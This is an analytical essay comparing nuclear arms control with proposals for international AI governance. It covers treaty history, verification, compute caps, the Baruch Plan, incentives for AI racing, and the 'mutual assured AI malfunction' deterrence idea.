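# Nuclear arms control as a model for AI governance: verification, step-by-step diplomacy and distant goals

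## What nuclear arms control is and how it came to be compared with AI

In nuclear arms control, states agree to limit their nuclear weapons and usually let others check that they comply. The agreements cover which states may have these weapons, how many the two largest nuclear powers may keep ready for launch, and whether anyone may test them. Most were made after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Since about 2015, researchers have studied this history for lessons about artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023, AI companies and campaigners have proposed international bodies and treaties that copy parts of nuclear arms control.

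### Three families of treaties

The crisis first led to a modest step, a direct emergency line between Washington and Moscow known as the "hotline", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Treaties followed, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sorts into three groups: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) forces, and bans on testing.

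The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dominates the first family. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, and every other member gives up nuclear weapons permanently. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes the treaty as a three-part bargain in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). States without nuclear weapons renounce them. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and accept inspection of how they use it. The five nuclear-weapon states commit to working toward disarmament. According to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a web page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), 191 states have joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons.

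Only the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, negotiated the second family of treaties. These mostly limited delivery vehicles, the missiles and bombers that carry warheads, and from 1991 they also capped the warheads deployed on them. The early treaties froze building programmes, and later ones required the two sides to destroy weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Test bans, the third family, restrict nuclear explosions but do not limit the size of arsenals.

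| Family | Agreement | Signed | Main rule | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Five regional treaties (Tlatelolco, Rarotonga, Bangkok, Pelindaba, Semipalatinsk) | 1967–2006 | No nuclear weapons in the region | In force |
| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | No new nuclear-weapon states | In force since 1970; extended indefinitely in 1995 |
| US–Soviet/Russian limits | SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | No new silos for long-range missiles; caps on submarine launch tubes | Expired 1977 |
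| | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | At most 200, later 100, missile interceptors each | US withdrew in 2002 |
| | SALT II | 1979 | 2,250 delivery vehicles each | Never in force |
| | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | US withdrew in 2019 |
| | START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 delivery vehicles each | Expired 2009 |
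| | START II | 1993 | 3,000–3,500 warheads each | Never in force |
| | Moscow Treaty (SORT) | 2002 | 1,700–2,200 warheads each | Gave way to New START in 2011 |
| | New START | 2010 | 1,550 warheads on 700 delivery vehicles each | Expired February 2026 |
| Test bans | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | No tests in the air, under water or in space | In force |
| | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | No US or Soviet weapon test above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 |
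| | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | The same ceiling for non-military explosions | In force since 1990 |
| | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | No nuclear explosions at all | Not in force |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specific states ratify it. Eight had not done so when Baker wrote in April 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification that November.

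In December 2026 no treaty in the second family is in force, because New START has expired, and nobody is negotiating a successor. At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no timetable or arms control talks, Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying that a formal dialogue would begin, Kommersant reported in *Рябков* (2026). China refuses three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the summit a missed opportunity and pointed out that the same three powers, with Britain and France, had held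 a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. The NPT survives, though its members ended their review conference in May without an agreed document for the third time running. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 620 of them Chinese, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The total has generally fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States scrapped old warheads faster than they fielded new ones, but SIPRI expects the trend to reverse.

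### Two kinds of verification

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement, and monitoring means gathering that evidence. Nuclear verification comes in two main forms. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) complain that AI writers who borrow from nuclear verification often switch freely between the two.

One form involves checks inside a single state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks that civilian nuclear programmes really are civilian. A state declares how much nuclear material it holds and where, and the agency's inspectors verify the declaration. These checks, called safeguards, aim to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a bomb. A state can be non-compliant because it diverts material or just because it refuses the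 checks. The NPT requires safeguards in the states that have renounced the bomb, but not in the five nuclear-weapon states.

The other form operates between rivals that have kept their weapons but agreed on limits, and no agency oversees them. Under START I and New START, American and Russian teams inspected each other's bases, and each government monitored the other with its own satellites and judged for itself whether the other was complying. The parties negotiate a new procedure each time. The INF Treaty allowed inspections on an unprecedented scale. For the test bans, governments rely mostly on distant instruments, including an international network of about 300 sensor stations.

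This distinction matters for AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the size of AI training runs. Inspectors would have to check commercial data centres doing mostly permitted work, much as in IAEA safeguards. But the parties would be armed rivals that had not given up the technology and would not readily let an agency judge their compliance. An "IAEA for AI" that covered the leading developers would have to inspect the kind of state that the NPT exempts from compulsory safeguards. Panda and McKeon also caution engineers that although technical limits have mattered in nuclear verification, the main obstacles have been political, both at home and abroad, and they expect the same for AI.

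### How frontier AI is made

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start close to random. During a training run, a program repeatedly feeds the model text, images or computer code, measures how far its output is from a target, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, developers add further rounds in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces whatever succeeded.

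All of this is arithmetic, so its amount is countable. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and the total for a run is its training compute. A common rule of thumb for the first and simplest phase is

compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word fragments in the training data).

A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 10 trillion word fragments thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A specialised AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need nearly 500 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips, wired together in one data centre, would finish in about 17 days. Training therefore takes place in buildings full of chips, with enough power and cooling to run them. The trained model, by contrast, is a file. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

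Large-scale training is the part of AI development most often compared with nuclear material. Baker explains that getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest part of making a bomb, while designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple. These materials are also rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A state that wants to stop the spread of bombs can therefore concentrate on one scarce physical input. The equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, since data and algorithms can be sent over a network. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and a serious training run needs thousands of them in one place or closely connected.

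The parallel is inexact in places. Chips emit nothing detectable at a distance, and copying a finished model has no nuclear equivalent. Panda adds, in his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, that physics largely determines how much plutonium is dangerous, but nobody can derive a dangerous amount of compute in the same way, because a model's capabilities also depend on data quality, training methods and model design.

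### From the Manhattan Project to draft treaties

The first researchers to compare the two fields in depth looked mostly at the 1940s, before nuclear arms control existed, to learn how people respond when they see a dangerous technology coming. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises three of these studies. Katja Grace (2015) studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt before the war to persuade colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret, and judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. These discussions led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. Toby Ord (2022) examined Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. He concluded that even security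 as tight as that at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, would leave rivals close behind, so AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of a long secret lead.

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" is a little younger. Legal and policy scholars were discussing the agency as a model by 2019 and 2021, as Hatz's references to Reinmar Nindler and Simon Chesterman show. OpenAI made the idea famous with *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published on May 22, six months after ChatGPT appeared. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority with power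 to inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enact it.

Models below the threshold would be exempt from all this. The three men did not explain which states would have to join or what would happen to a state that refused. Nuclear negotiators spent most of their effort on those questions. The three also did not want a ban. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like worldwide surveillance and might still fail.

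In the same month, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics objected to the comparison immediately and still do. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford, argued that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

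Proposals meanwhile grew more specific. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti published a preprint on a treaty to cap compute worldwide. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) took its name and structure from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 initiative that led to the IAEA. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from non-members. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, drafted a complete agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, set out article by article like an arms treaty. More drafts followed in 2026.

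Nuclear specialists have mostly responded to the comparison with AI with interest and doubt. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 60 people from both fields to a roundtable in Washington. Participants doubted that anyone could build an AI counterpart to the whole non-proliferation system, and thought small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular exchanges between experts were more plausible starting points. Researchers at Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubt that superpower arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers, and hope that diplomatic interest in the dangers of AI might restart work on nuclear ones.

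### What the comparison is good for

By 2025 this literature was large enough for a systematic review. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA". She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear case for insight. She excluded works that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only wanted existing law to cover particular uses such as AI weapons. Including works added from reference lists, the review covered 43 works.

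She groups them by the problem they address. The first group deals with the early years of a transformative technology, like the studies of the 1940s. The second covers strategy between rival powers. In this group, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would perish. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states refrain from a bid for dominance because rivals could sabotage it. The third group concerns international institutions and agreements, and includes the arguments over an IAEA for AI. The fourth and newest concerns safety regulation inside one country. It draws more on nuclear power stations than on bombs, covering questions such as how regulators license a plant, who pays after an accident and how operators report near-misses.

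Critics of this work usually object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop, it consists largely of software, it changes fast, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but does not think they rule out the comparison, because the writers she reviewed use the nuclear case in three ways that do not require a close likeness. First, they borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability to describe a rivalry precisely, including where AI differs from the nuclear case. Second, they draw warnings from it. The Baruch Plan looked to Moscow like a way of locking in American dominance, and a plan for AI that locked in one country's lead would probably look the same to its rivals. Third, they use it to widen the range of what people will discuss, since governments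 once considered international control of uranium and anyone who calls such control of AI chips unthinkable has to account for that.

Her argument is sound as far as it goes, though her selection of works favours it. The review included a work only if its author had drawn on the nuclear case for insight, so outright dismissals of the comparison, many of which appeared in newspapers and magazines, were unlikely to be included. The three uses also omit the one that matters most to somebody drafting a treaty, which is to take a nuclear mechanism that worked and apply it to AI. For that use, the similarity between AI and nuclear weapons does matter, and how similar they must be depends on the mechanism. A hotline needs only two governments that want to be able to talk, while a rule that counts missile silos needs something as large and as fixed in place as a silo.

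## Judging whether rivals have a reason to restrain themselves

Inspectors can only check compliance with an agreement that rivals have already made. Rivals make one when each expects to do better if both hold back than if neither does, and it is not obvious that the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, expect that. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists AI among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, but governments also hold talks when they don't intend to give anything up.

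American and Soviet diplomats failed to agree on nuclear control in 1946, but in 1972 their governments signed SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By then both governments saw the same danger, neither could escape it by striking first, neither was far ahead, and each owned its weapons outright. AI meets these conditions unevenly at best.

### What the nuclear rivals had in common

After August 1945 nobody doubted that one bomb could destroy a city. Later scares reminded people of the danger, including the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the Cuban crisis of 1962. AI has caused no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two specialists in military technology, make this part of their case against the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for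 AI Governance* (2025). They argue that the non-proliferation system relies on a "unique global consensus" that came from the bomb's actual use. Singer (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that Washington and Beijing cannot yet agree on what AI's most serious risks are.

Hiroshima alone did not produce a treaty, though. The first attempt at control collapsed within eighteen months, and the first ban on testing took eighteen years. Governments have also banned weapons without a disaster to prompt them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit, where nobody had stationed any, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Neither is strong evidence that governments would give up advanced AI because of a forecast, because neither superpower badly wanted bombs in orbit and the United States had already renounced biological weapons before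 the convention.

Mutual vulnerability came from technology. Once each side had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, enough of them would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates the restraining effect of this vulnerability to the late 1950s. Each side also gave up little by accepting limits, since a few hundred extra missiles would not have let it escape retaliation. AI has no clear equivalent of this mutual vulnerability, and it could undo the nuclear kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI systems that could find submarines in a "transparent ocean" or locate mobile missile launchers. A state that expected such a breakthrough would see its lead in AI as a way to escape vulnerability.

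Rough parity mattered most for agreements that capped forces. The SALT talks opened in November 1969, when the Soviet Union was drawing level in long-range missiles. Smaller measures did not require parity. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, when they had about 28,000 and 4,000 warheads respectively. In AI, the balance depends on what is measured. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson finds China behind in advanced chips and the best models, but ahead in electricity generation and in how fast it can build data centres. China also has a near-monopoly on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

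### Private companies and public releases

A Soviet or American leader who signed a treaty could order the armed forces to carry it out, but frontier AI belongs to companies. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons, a scholar of nuclear politics, compares the companies' chief executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She writes that releasing a model doesn't kill anyone within half an hour, but one person's decision could still lead to harm for millions when others misuse the model. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

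Arms control has covered privately owned facilities before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, each member state passes laws that bind its own chemical industry, and international inspectors visit commercial plants. IAEA inspectors also visit power stations owned by companies. These arrangements depend on governments being willing to regulate their own industries, and Ferguson's account of American policy up to early June 2026 describes a government that was unwilling to do so. In March the White House had asked Congress not to create a federal rulemaking body for AI. The federal centre for AI standards had a budget of $10 million. An executive order of June 2 asked companies to submit powerful models for review before release but did not require them to.

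Ankit Panda and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche therefore put domestic rules first. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. But companies usually object to strict domestic rules on the grounds that their foreign competitors would face none, so domestic rules and an international agreement may have to advance together.

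In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons quotes, Panda and LaRoche also argued that nothing in the nuclear field compares to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. The closest case is probably Atoms for Peace, under which the United States and its allies spread research reactors and nuclear know-how around the world. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. Inspectors can return to a reactor year after year, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, so an agreement that covers such models has to take effect before their release.

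### Whether AI is the kind of thing a treaty can limit

Horowitz and Kahn make three further arguments about the technology itself. The first is the common objection that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, whereas nuclear fission has one dominant strategic use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

Most treaty proposals, though, would leave nearly all AI alone and limit only the largest training runs or the most capable models, much as the NPT allows civilian reactors to keep running. The argument is stronger as a claim about economic cost. Inspecting a uranium enrichment plant costs an economy almost nothing, but a cap on frontier training would restrict something that governments and investors expect to drive growth for decades, so they would need a much stronger reason to accept it.

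The next argument is that nuclear weapons have binary value and AI has continuous value. A state with one crude bomb is in a different position from a state with none, while an AI system is useful roughly in proportion to how well it performs. This makes the NPT hard to copy, because the treaty relies on a sharp line between having the bomb and not having it. The difference matters much less for a bargain between two states that already have the technology. SALT and New START limited the size of arsenals, and 1,550 warheads are not different in kind from 1,600. Continuous value may make limits easier to accept, because a state that gives up a little capability loses only a little of the benefit.

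Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence could be an exception if its creator gained a lasting first-mover advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. This is the case that most people drafting nuclear-style treaties worry about. Restraint is also hardest to get in this case, because the prize for racing would be greatest.

Their last argument is about excludability, meaning how far others can be kept from getting an essential input. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control the scarce materials. Such a cartel seems hard to sustain for chips, even though one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms have every incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms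 reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the same supply chain that chips now have the strategic importance that uranium once had.

The history of uranium suggests that both descriptions are partly right. Nuclear controls were also evaded. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls delayed the spread of nuclear technology by decades in most places and failed in some. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls cause delay and ask how to use that time. It could be used to negotiate an agreement, although in AI the delay may be a year or two.

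Instead of an agency like the IAEA, they recommend standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for air travel. Those bodies succeed because every member gains from a shared standard whatever its rivals do. Such bodies would help with product safety and testing, but they have no record of stopping a great power from building something it wants.

### The Baruch Plan

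In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to hand the technology to an international body. Anja Manuel, a foreign policy consultant, calls the offer "unprecedented and noble" in *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*. The Soviet government thought it was a trap, and the details of the offer made both views possible.

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out international control of atomic energy. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson led a committee to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, headed its panel of consultants. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical ideas. If states owned uranium mines and reactors and promised to use them peacefully, inspectors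 would have to watch every plant for small diversions of material, since the same plant could serve peaceful or military purposes. The panel judged that no inspectorate could do this reliably.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run everything dangerous: the uranium and thorium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. States would keep the safer work, such as small research reactors, under licence. Inspectors would no longer have to judge what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one at all would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A state that seized the plants on its own soil would reveal its intentions, and other states would have plants of their own and perhaps a year to respond before it had a bomb.

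President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch kept the authority but added penalties. Violators would face certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Acheson thought this addition did more harm than good, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. Under the plan Baruch presented on June 14, 1946, controls would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system was working.

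Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-offer that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. International control could come later, and the veto would stay. On July 1 the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test planned before the talks began. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

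Moscow had several reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. In the early stages it would have had to open its territory to surveys and foreign inspectors, a conflict between transparency and security that recurs throughout later arms control. The United States would meanwhile have kept its bombs, and it could have permanently kept the knowledge of how to make them. The Western powers had a dependable majority at the UN, so without a veto the Soviet government would have depended on its opponents to decide when each stage was complete. In August 1945 Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He may well have refused any plan that stopped it, as many historians think, so it is hard to know how much Baruch's changes hurt the plan's chances.

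Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude from these years that a frightening new technology can create wide support for radical schemes of control, but that some of this support is shallow or cynical, and officials may back a plan because they expect the other side to refuse it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, see the same weakness in proposals that lock in a leader's advantage, because the states that are behind have little reason to accept them.

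AI proposals can easily have this fault. Suppose the United States offered inspection of all large data centres, with a cap on training at the level its own companies had just reached. Chinese developers would have to stop short of a level that American developers had already reached, and the American companies would keep their models. Beijing would also read the offer alongside other American statements. Ferguson quotes a policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026, which urged the United States to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". If a cap followed such a campaign, it would look like the final step in securing that lead.

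### Why a leader might sign

The Baruch Plan failed because the follower refused, but a leader has its own reasons to avoid a fair agreement. A small example shows when. Suppose an agreement that both sides keep is worth 5 to each. If they race, the winner gets 10, the loser gets 0, and each pays 1 for the effort. Let *p* be the leader's chance of winning. Let *q* be the chance that the race ends with an AI system that nobody controls, which costs each side 10. Then

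leader's payoff from racing = (1 − *q*) × 10*p* − 10*q* − 1,

and the follower's is the same with 1 − *p* in place of *p*. The numbers are invented, but they show how the incentives move.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Leader's payoff from racing | Follower's payoff from racing | Who prefers the agreement (5 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even race | 50% | 0% | 4 | 4 | Both |
| Durable lead | 90% | 0% | 8 | 0 | Follower only |
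| Durable lead, shared danger | 90% | 30% | 2.3 | −3.3 | Both |

When a race is even, an agreement saves both sides the expense of competing, and neither gives up anything on average. The superpowers were in roughly this position in 1972. A leader that expects to stay ahead would be giving up a probable win for a share, so it has no reason to sign unless it fears losing control. With these numbers, it would sign once it puts the chance of losing control, *q*, above about 16 per cent. That threshold falls to about 3 per cent if losing control counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, which is closer to how people worried about extinction see it.

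A state that cheated by racing in secret while its rival kept the agreement would be sure to win. Its payoff would be 9 − 20*q*, which beats the agreement whenever *q* is below 20 per cent. A leader who puts the danger between 16 and 20 per cent therefore wants the agreement but would rather break it undetected, which is the situation verification is meant to address. Above 20 per cent, even successful cheating is worse than keeping the agreement. That conclusion is fragile, though, because a secret racer with no competitor could go slowly and carefully, and might think its own *q* was much lower.

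The leading rival's decision depends on how big it believes its lead is, and that belief can be badly wrong. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed only four. The lead in AI looks even shorter. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match its Mythos model, which is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, within six to eighteen months. A lead that short is worth defending above all else only if something decisive can happen in that time, for instance if AI begins to improve itself so fast that the gap widens permanently. People who expect this have the strongest reason to race, but they usually also have the strongest fear of losing control.

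It also matters whose AI the leader fears. According to Ferguson, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", and also worried that somebody could use AI to make something ten times worse than Covid. But someone who fears other people's AI can conclude that they should get further ahead, so *q* in the table has to include the leader's own project. Hendrycks and colleagues state the necessary belief, that a state which loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers every state, including itself. Even a sincere belief in the danger does not always slow the person who holds it, since Elon Musk has said that AI is a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported, and he runs a company that builds it.

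### Sabotage as a substitute for mutual vulnerability

A leader that does not fear its own AI might still have reason to fear its rivals. This is the idea behind "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues modelled on mutual assured destruction. They argue that if a state makes an all-out bid for superintelligence, its rivals have good reason to stop it. If the bid succeeds, the rivals will be at that state's mercy, and if it fails through loss of control, they will suffer along with everyone else. The rivals could spy on the project, use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers already face this threat, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

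In the example above, sabotage lowers the value of racing. The leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning and no fear of losing control would do better with the agreement if its rival could wreck the project more than a third of the time. This would be true even if the rival were far behind.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the parallel in 2025, soon after the paper appeared. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, based on its judgment of what is happening inside a building. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, called this an observability problem. A spy agency might miss an algorithmic advance that needed no new data centre, or mistake an ordinary commercial training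 run for a bid for dominance. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since developers can keep copies of their weights elsewhere.

A threat to bomb the territory of a nuclear-armed state is also hard to believe. States have attacked nuclear programmes in weaker countries that had no bomb, as the United States and Israel did in Iran in June 2025. But American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could not have replied with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that most sabotage would be covert and much less severe than bombing, and that a leader in AI will be deterred if it merely doubts that its project will survive. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, although a developer can spend heavily on defending against them.

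Their own advice for keeping the situation stable resembles arms control. They want governments to tell each other what would provoke which response, build AI data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency into what happens there. A state that did these things would help its rivals threaten it. The superpowers accepted something similar in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, when each agreed not to build a full defence against the other's missiles, but by then both had concluded that such a defence probably would not work. An American government that thought it could protect its data centres would have to choose to leave them exposed, so the question is again whether it wants a bargain at all.

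### A détente while one side is behind

Ferguson argues that the United States and China should reach an AI agreement now, without waiting for parity. He builds on *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), in which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison called for talks between the two countries. He accepts that Soviet leaders would not discuss limits until they had caught up, but he thinks China has the opposite incentive. Because China is behind, it has to worry that the United States will use its lead in AI for a crippling cyberattack before China can defend itself. He compares the present with 1945 to 1949, but sees less self-restraint in Washington today than under Truman.

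Ferguson thinks the United States also has reasons to settle. A frightened China might move first, most likely against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips that the American lead depends on. It could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring the United States to resist. The war with Iran has run down American stocks of munitions, and the federal government has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024. Ferguson concludes that the United States is in no position for an uncontrolled race. He wants the two countries to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the superpowers worked together on the NPT. He also wants the American companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

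The main problem with Ferguson's argument is the counter-example of 1946, when the Soviet Union was behind and more exposed to attack than China is now, yet Stalin refused the offer and went on to build a bomb. China could respond to its vulnerability by signing a treaty, but it could also try to catch up or make the move against Taiwan that Ferguson himself fears. His case is stronger on the American side, because he includes a risk of racing that the simple table leaves out, namely that China may start a war over the chips.

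American opponents of an agreement draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish defence think tank, agrees that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, but treats this as a reason to refuse. It argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not, as happened with Soviet arms control. The Soviet record is more mixed. Moscow ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, but it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, which American inspectors monitored. The difference between the two legal systems is therefore a good argument against an agreement that nobody can verify.

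Ferguson's proposal combines two bargains that need different conditions. A limit on what the two leading countries build needs something like parity, or a shared fear of their own systems. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from everyone else needs much less. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT together during the Vietnam War, while each was still enlarging its arsenal, because neither wanted more nuclear powers. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether highly capable AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If it would mainly spread destructive power, Washington and Beijing already have a common interest, because a terrorist could use an American or a Chinese model equally well. But both governments would have to persuade their own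 companies to stop publishing the weights of such models, even though publishing them brings the companies customers and influence.

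## Setting a distant goal and deciding what it is for

The United States and the Soviet Union could draft the NPT between themselves, but it was worth little until the states that might otherwise build a bomb agreed to join. Part of what those states received in return was a promise of eventual disarmament. The nuclear powers have not disarmed, but governments and campaigners have since used the goal as one side of a legal bargain, a test of whether a smaller step leads in the right direction, a demand for a mass movement to rally behind, and a source of legitimacy for officials who ask other countries to accept limits. People who want to prevent superintelligence now have a distant goal too, and the nuclear record gives some idea of how that goal could help them.

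### The promise in Article VI

The American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of August 1967 contained no duty to disarm. States without the bomb insisted on one. Under Article VI, every member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race, on nuclear disarmament and on general disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring nuclear disarmament talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands later sued Britain, India and Pakistan for failing to meet this obligation, but the court dismissed the cases in 2016 on procedural grounds.

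The disarmament promise in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not shrink arsenals by itself. The world had about 39,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. The long decline since then began only when relations between Washington and Moscow changed.

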